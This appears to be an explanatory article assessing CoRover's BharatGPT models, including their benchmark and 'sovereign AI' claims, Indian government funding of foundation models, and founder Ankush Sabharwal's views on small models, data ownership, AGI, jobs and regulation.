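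Those three tests are in English, so they don't measure how well the model handles Hindi or Tamil. The comparison also leaves out Llama 3.2 3B, the likely base model, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from CoRover's training and how much from Meta's.

CoRover emphasised Mini's "efficiency index", its average test score divided by its number of parameters in billions. Mini's index is 64.6, compared with 32.0 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 1.7B and 1.7 for the Indian company Sarvam AI's 30-billion-parameter model. These figures imply average scores of about 32 for Mini, 54 for Qwen and 51 for Sarvam, so Mini did much worse on the tests themselves. The index favours small models so heavily that a half-billion-parameter model guessing at random on four-option questions would get 50, a higher index than Qwen's.

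CoRover also reported "Top-K Accuracy of 100%" and context precision of 88.75% for Mini in RAG, and concluded that the model had "near-zero hallucination". Both metrics normally measure the search that supplies passages to the model. Top-K accuracy is how often the right passage is among the few returned, and context precision reflects how many of the returned passages are relevant. A model can still give a wrong answer after receiving the right passage.

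Tests by outsiders are scarce. In *Running and testing / BharatGPT-3B-Indic*, a user named Dave asked the 3B model to translate "I am a gujarati" into Gujarati and got a sentence meaning "My name is Gujarati". The model made the same mistake after the instructions were changed to mention Gujarati. A couple of sentences cannot establish how good a model is, but the request was simple, and Gujarati is one of the 11 languages listed on the model's card.

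The accuracy figures in CoRover's marketing refer to its assistants. In a table on the launch page, CoRover claims that answers are "consistently above 90%" accurate and enters "NA" for ChatGPT. It also wrongly states there that ChatGPT takes instructions only in English. Microsoft quoted 90% for AskDisha in 2021, before BharatGPT existed, so the figure is not evidence of what the new model added.

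Sabharwal later made a stronger claim in TechGraph's *India's BharatGPT Moment*: "We have even signed SLAs with 99%-100% accuracy, and we delivered." An SLA, or service-level agreement, is the part of a contract that sets the standard a supplier must meet. An assistant that mostly returns approved answers to a short list of questions could plausibly reach 99%, particularly if the contract excludes questions the assistant declines to answer. Sabharwal named no client and did not explain how the contracts define accuracy. None of the published tests supports such a figure for open-ended questions.

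### "India's first LLM" and "sovereign AI"

Inc42 reported that CoRover launched BharatGPT as India's "first-ever large language model". If that means the first model an Indian company trained from scratch, Sabharwal's own account from three months earlier rules it out. If adapted models count, CoRover would have to show that no other Indian developer had adapted one sooner. The launch page makes a narrower claim, that BharatGPT was the only "Indigenous" Indian platform offering generative AI by video, voice and text in more than 14 Indian languages. By September 2026 Sabharwal was no longer insisting on being first. When exchange4media asked whether BharatGPT could become India's first indigenous LLM, he said, "I'm not in race anyways".

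He has used the term "sovereign" more consistently. In an announcement with Tata Communications, which runs data centres and cloud services in India, he called CoRover the first company in the country to offer sovereign AI.

Whether that is right depends on what a country has to control to be sovereign. Business Today (2026) set the strictest standard. It held that sovereignty covers everything from data to hardware, and that a country that cannot make its own GPUs remains exposed to export restrictions. No Indian model meets that standard yet. i24NEWS noted that India still imports the GPUs for its most demanding systems, and Sabharwal acknowledged there that producing advanced ones at home was a work in progress.

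Ramakrishnan, of BharatGen, proposes a less demanding standard. He told Shaastra, a magazine from IIT Madras, that India must control "the data, the architecture, the training process" and the values a model learns in its final training. BharatGPT partly meets this standard, because CoRover chose the fine-tuning data and did the fine-tuning itself. But Google designed and originally trained Gemma, and Meta very probably did the same for the 3B model.

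CoRover's case is about where data are kept. The first highlight on its launch page is "Data remains in India", and the company said that hosting on Google Cloud would ensure data sovereignty. Google has data centres in India, so both statements could be true. But storing data in India does not put them fully under Indian control, because US law can oblige an American company to hand over data it holds abroad.

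The company's later products answer that objection better. Clients can use Tata's Indian cloud or run BharatGPT on their own machines. CoRover developed an offline version of Mini with Intel for places that restrict cloud use, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *CoRover, Intel Roll Out BharatGPT Mini for Fully Offline AI*. It also sells a desktop appliance built on NVIDIA chips. A bank that runs the model in its own building doesn't have to send customers' questions to anyone else, and no foreign supplier can switch off the installed copy. For many clients, this may matter more than who did the original training. Their use of the model is sovereign, but India still depends on foreign developers for the next base model.

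CoRover's launch page also proposed a "SovereignGPT" for other countries, with names such as BritGPT and NipponGPT. An Indian company could sell Britain a sovereign model only if "sovereign" refers to control over data and use, since under Ramakrishnan's definition Britain would have to train its own.

### The IndiaAI Mission and government money

The Indian government has been funding the more demanding kind of sovereignty through its IndiaAI Mission, which supports teams that build foundation models, large general-purpose models that others can adapt. The mission had received 506 proposals by the end of April 2025, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). It first chose Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI. A later group included BharatGen, Fractal Analytics, Tech Mahindra, Avataar AI, Zeinteiq and Genloop. CoRover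 is not among these ten.

One result of the programme is Chariot-1, which the government launched in November 2026. Its developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, trained the models from scratch in India, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). IANS counts Chariot among the first four teams, although the 2025 list has no company of that name. *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026) names Suvrat Bhooshan as a co-founder of Chariot. He also founded Gan AI, so Chariot is probably its successor. The largest Chariot-1 language model has 10.7 billion parameters, of which it uses about 4 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word).

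Because Chariot built its model from scratch, it could change how the model splits Indian text into tokens. Developers normally fix this method before training begins, and systems designed mainly around English tend to break Indian words into many small pieces, which makes each sentence slower and more expensive to process. Chariot mapped 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters. The ministry reported that Indian text then needed as little as two-fifths of the tokens that OpenAI's system uses, and that performance in Indian languages improved by 5% to 8% with the same amount of computing. A company that fine-tunes Llama or Gemma largely inherits the original developer's way of splitting text, and replacing it requires much more retraining.

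The claim that the government funded BharatGPT comes from a newsletter article, *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, which called CoRover's 3.2-billion-parameter model "India's first government-funded multimodal model". A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text and speech. The published 3B model produces only text, and the platform around it provides voice.

The newsletter most likely confused BharatGPT with BharatGen, which fits the description almost word for word. The Department of Science and Technology's *Launch of BharatGen* calls that project the first "Government supported Multimodal Large Language Model Initiative". BharatGen received ₹235 crore (₹2.35 billion) from the department and another ₹1,058 crore under the IndiaAI Mission, according to the department's *Dr. Jitendra Singh hails "BharatGen"*.

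CoRover has had other kinds of public support. BHASHINI supplies it with language technology, and a venture fund belonging to the state-owned Canara Bank owns shares in the company, but neither is a government grant for building BharatGPT.

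## Sabharwal's public views on AI

Sabharwal set out his current views in interviews with exchange4media in September 2026 and the Israeli channel i24NEWS that November. "I think we are not in the race," he told i24NEWS, referring to the contest between the United States and China to build the largest models. He wants India to lead in using AI.

### India as the largest user

He told exchange4media that India could do this because its population is young and comfortable with technology, and because it has already adopted digital systems on a huge scale, such as Aadhaar (the national biometric identity system) and UPI. He expects Indians to take up AI just as readily and become "the fastest and the largest AI adopters in the world". He argued that existing models have shown that the technology works, so the remaining job is to make it useful. He added that India could "define our own terms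 of leaderboard" and would lead on whatever terms it chose, which is hard to dispute because a country that picks its own measure can pick one that puts it first.

Language is also part of Sabharwal's case. India's constitution recognises 22 languages, and he told the journalist Amish Devagon at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 that he estimated only 10% of Indians know English, according to the automated transcript in Digital Watch's *Need and Impact of Full Stack Sovereign AI by CoRover BharatGPT* (2026). That November, he told i24NEWS, "If any AI system works well in India, it works everywhere."

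Sabharwal had been less confident in April 2024, when he told Gupta that India had enough technology but that he was "not seeing the acceptability" of AI applications among Indians. He also said that what CoRover made for India might not appeal globally. Each position suited the company's plans at the time. In 2024 CoRover was closing its foreign subsidiaries, and by February 2026 Sabharwal said it had started making sovereign AI for other countries.

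Sabharwal sees no conflict between sovereign AI and foreign partners. He called Israel a natural partner, saying its research and technology companies complement India's large market. According to Republic World's *India Needs Purpose-Driven AI, Not One-Size-Fits-All*, he had earlier defined sovereignty more strictly at the Delhi summit, saying that a sovereign model should start in India and that "all the ingredients should be from India", meaning the data. CoRover's newest published model starts from Google's Gemma, so the company's practice is closer to his looser view.

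Devagon asked Sabharwal several times to criticise the government's AI policy. He praised it for giving developers free GPUs and money to build models, which Devagon called "a politically correct answer". When pressed again, he suggested that the government fund the people "who use our applications". That would support adoption, which he recommends, and also subsidise CoRover's customers.

### Raghavan's case for building models

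Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, compares India's position in AI to its colonial trade, when it exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. In Business Today's *India's ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), he argued that India now exports data and imports intelligence, and must avoid becoming a digital colony. As the headline suggests, he shares some of Sabharwal's impatience with the question of when India will have its own ChatGPT. But in Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026), he said he wants the country to invest in its own models, computing and talent.

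Sabharwal and Raghavan both start from the quantity of data Indians produce. Sabharwal told Devagon that data was AI's raw material and that 1.4 or 1.5 billion people generate it simply by living. He treats this as an advantage India already has. Raghavan believes most of the value goes to whoever turns the data into a model.

Foreign models are also trained on little of that data. Raghavan put the Indian share at under 1% in Business Standard's *Sarvam likely to unveil India's maiden sovereign AI model by February*. The article also reported that Sarvam planned to train on more than 17 trillion tokens, 17% to 20% of them from Indian data. Fine-tuning can add Indian data later, but usually in far smaller amounts.

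Raghavan's argument grew stronger in June 2026, when the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models, as Shaastra reported. In Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026), Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's chief executive, warned Indians not to confuse the two. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis.

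The same episode led others in India to argue for small language models, a position closer to Sabharwal's. Once downloaded, a small open model keeps working whatever the US government decides, even if the next version depends on a foreign developer.

Raghavan's view suits his company as well. Sarvam raised $300 million in June, 75 times CoRover's Series A, and plans a trillion-parameter model, according to *Made In India AI Sarvam To Build 1-Trillion-Parameter Model* (Ghosh, 2026). CoRover could not afford to build such a model even if Sabharwal wanted to. The two strategies can coexist, with a few Indian companies building large models and many more applying them, but Sabharwal's depends on others continuing to build them.

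### Many small models

Sabharwal prefers small AI models, each built for a particular purpose, and imagines there could eventually be "millions" of them. He told exchange4media that he had yet to meet a single brain that knew everything. In February he told Republic World that small models cost less, respond faster, use less energy and are less likely to invent answers.

The first three advantages are real for a narrow task. Shaastra reported that training a frontier model can cost more than $1 billion. Many businesses do not need a model that large. The claim about invented answers is weaker, because a small model has less general knowledge and can still guess when a question goes beyond it. Supplying the right documents helps, but it helps large models too.

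Sabharwal also told Republic World that one model covering health, finance, travel and law "is not possible at all", but general-purpose models already answer questions in all four. A stronger argument would be that a specialised model can be cheaper or easier to check in any one of these fields.

Using millions of models would also require a system for choosing between them. A single question from a patient disputing a hospital bill might involve medicine, insurance and law. Software would have to identify the right models, pass information between them and settle any contradictions. Somebody would also have to test and update each model.

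Karna Chokshi, who runs a company that makes voice assistants, described a compromise at another summit session. According to Digital Watch's *Building the Next Wave of AI* (2026), businesses often start with a large model to get a product working, then move to a smaller one once they know exactly what they need. This treats model size as an engineering choice, which is probably the most practical approach. CoRover sells small models adapted to particular industries.

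### Models that belong to their users

Sabharwal wants individuals to have personal language models too. "So, why LLM becomes the owner of the data?" he asked exchange4media. He thinks people should own the content they create and decide whether to share or sell it, while AI companies act as custodians, like the operators of a database.

The database comparison is accurate if the personal data stay in separate files. The model can search a user's notes and messages as needed, and the user can delete a file or move it to another supplier. But training a model on those files spreads their influence across its parameters. Deleting the files doesn't remove that influence, and removing it may require retraining.

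One person doesn't write enough to train a language model. Writing 1,000 words a day for 50 years would produce about 18 million words, a tiny fraction of the 17 trillion tokens Sarvam planned to use. A personal model would therefore have to start from one trained on other people's writing. It would also need a device or private server to run on, and a rule for messages that belong partly to someone else. Sabharwal has not explained how he would handle any of this.

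His company already sells part of the idea to organisations, which can run BharatGPT on their own machines. It is less clear how the idea applies to the people who use those organisations' assistants. Sabharwal told Republic World that CoRover built BharatGPT from text, voice and video collected over the years, and that a billion users of its assistants had given it "the right ingredients". He did not say whether those users had agreed to this or could withdraw their data.

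### Creators' pay and the ANI ruling

Sabharwal told exchange4media that writers and other creators should choose whether AI companies may use their work and, if so, whether to give it away or take a share of the value it generates. "At least, there should be attribution," he added.

Attribution is easiest when an assistant retrieves a document to answer a question, because the software can record which document it used. CoRover's grounded answers with references already work roughly this way. Working out what one article contributed to a model trained on trillions of tokens is much harder, and Sabharwal did not propose a formula for it.

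He had described CoRover's own practice differently in February. "We have not given any money to anyone to procure data," he told Devagon, presenting BharatGPT as belonging to the whole country because Indians contributed their languages and voices. (The automated transcript splits the quoted sentence between the two speakers, but only Sabharwal could have been speaking for CoRover.) CoRover sells services built on BharatGPT, and he did not mention sharing that income with the contributors, though they may have given their data willingly.

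Indian courts have so far been more favourable to AI developers than his principle would be. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT and the reproduction of its work in answers. It asked the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from storing or using its work while the case continued. Bhalla and Singhal reported in *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms* that Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026.

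The court found that temporarily storing ANI's articles for training fell within ANI's right to control copying. But it held, on a first view of the case, that an exception called fair dealing protected OpenAI. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, a law firm's reading of the ruling, stresses that these findings are provisional and have no bearing on the final outcome.

According to Thyagarajan in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court also held that developing LLMs would become economically unviable if training required licences from many sources. The same objection applies to Sabharwal's rule, which would require at least the permission of each creator. The rule could also affect CoRover, whose published models build on ones that foreign companies trained.

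ANI has challenged the ruling, arguing that Indian law allows fair dealing for particular purposes, not the broader American fair use. The court asked OpenAI to respond in September, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

### General intelligence

Sabharwal told exchange4media that the world was "very very far away" from artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He reasons that current systems depend on written data, but people also have instincts, emotions and experience that they never write down. He thinks personal models could eventually capture some of this.

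Others expect much faster progress. At the February summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said early forms of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Altman and Sabharwal both have products to sell, so the performance of AI systems is better evidence than either man's forecast.

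By December 2026, AI models could do far more than repeat what people had written. OpenAI's AI had proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof, as Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). Developers now also train models on images and sound, and by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, so written data no longer limit models in the way Sabharwal describes.

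His point about unwritten knowledge has better support. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a kind of judgement that comes partly from experience, by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century. People can disagree about whether that is "far", but "very very far" is too confident given how quickly AI systems are improving. Sabharwal himself rated them highly elsewhere in the interview. He replied "No, no, it can" when told that AI could not conduct a conversation like the one he was having.

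### Jobs

In April 2024 Sabharwal said that AI would never cause a mass loss of jobs. He told Gupta that a few jobs and functions might disappear, but that a company that wanted to grow would find uses for good employees.

By February 2026, Sabharwal was describing much larger cuts in the labour needed for a task. He told Devagon that work that once took 100 people in an Indian IT services company might now take ten, or "even 2 people". He said companies that charge by the hour would lose income, and recommended charging for the value of the result, as CoRover says it does. He expected clients to order more software as it became cheaper.

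That could protect a company's revenue without protecting its workers' jobs. If ten people can do the work of 100, clients must order ten times as much work to keep everyone employed, or fifty times as much if two people can do it. Sabharwal gave no evidence that demand would grow that much.

In September Sabharwal accepted that AI would displace jobs. He told exchange4media that society might have to rethink employment and wealth, and that if AI did everything, people would have to ask why they needed jobs or money. He did not say how displaced workers would live in the meantime, though in February he had called for more training in AI skills, which would help some of them.

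Sabharwal's view has changed a lot since 2024, although he already accepted then that some jobs would disappear. CoRover's marketing makes the optimistic version of his view hard to defend, because a call centre would struggle to save the promised 70% without employing fewer people.

### Regulation, "wise" AI and loss of control

Sabharwal welcomes regulation. "We see this as good news," he told TechGraph, arguing that rules would make AI safer and more transparent and give large organisations the confidence to use it. He said CoRover was building in watermarks, records for auditors and consent-based data handling, and listed its security and privacy certifications. Rules requiring such features would help CoRover against competitors that lack them. He did not name a law he supported or a kind of AI he wanted governments to restrict.

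He also wants India to build "wise" AI, and told exchange4media that the rest of the world may be trying to make AI "polite". He credited the idea to the leadership of the prime minister, Narendra Modi, but did not define wisdom or suggest how to test for it. He may mean that an assistant should sometimes tell people what they do not want to hear. For example, a bank's assistant might advise a customer against a loan. That advice could conflict with CoRover's offer to charge clients when they make more money.

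Sabharwal has said very little about the more serious dangers of AI. His closest known remark on loss of control came in February, when Devagon asked who would control AI in 50 years. He answered that humans would, because human intelligence had created it. But creating something does not guarantee control over it, and he did not say how humans would keep control.

Sabharwal has made no known public statement about catastrophic risk or the deliberate misuse of AI, such as in cyberattacks. He presented watermarking as a compliance feature, though it could also help expose faked images or recordings. He sat on a summit panel, "Responsible AI for Bharat", according to CUTS International's *THE TALK* (2026). Neither that bulletin nor Shrikanth G's longer account in *India AI Summit* attributes a specific remark to him.
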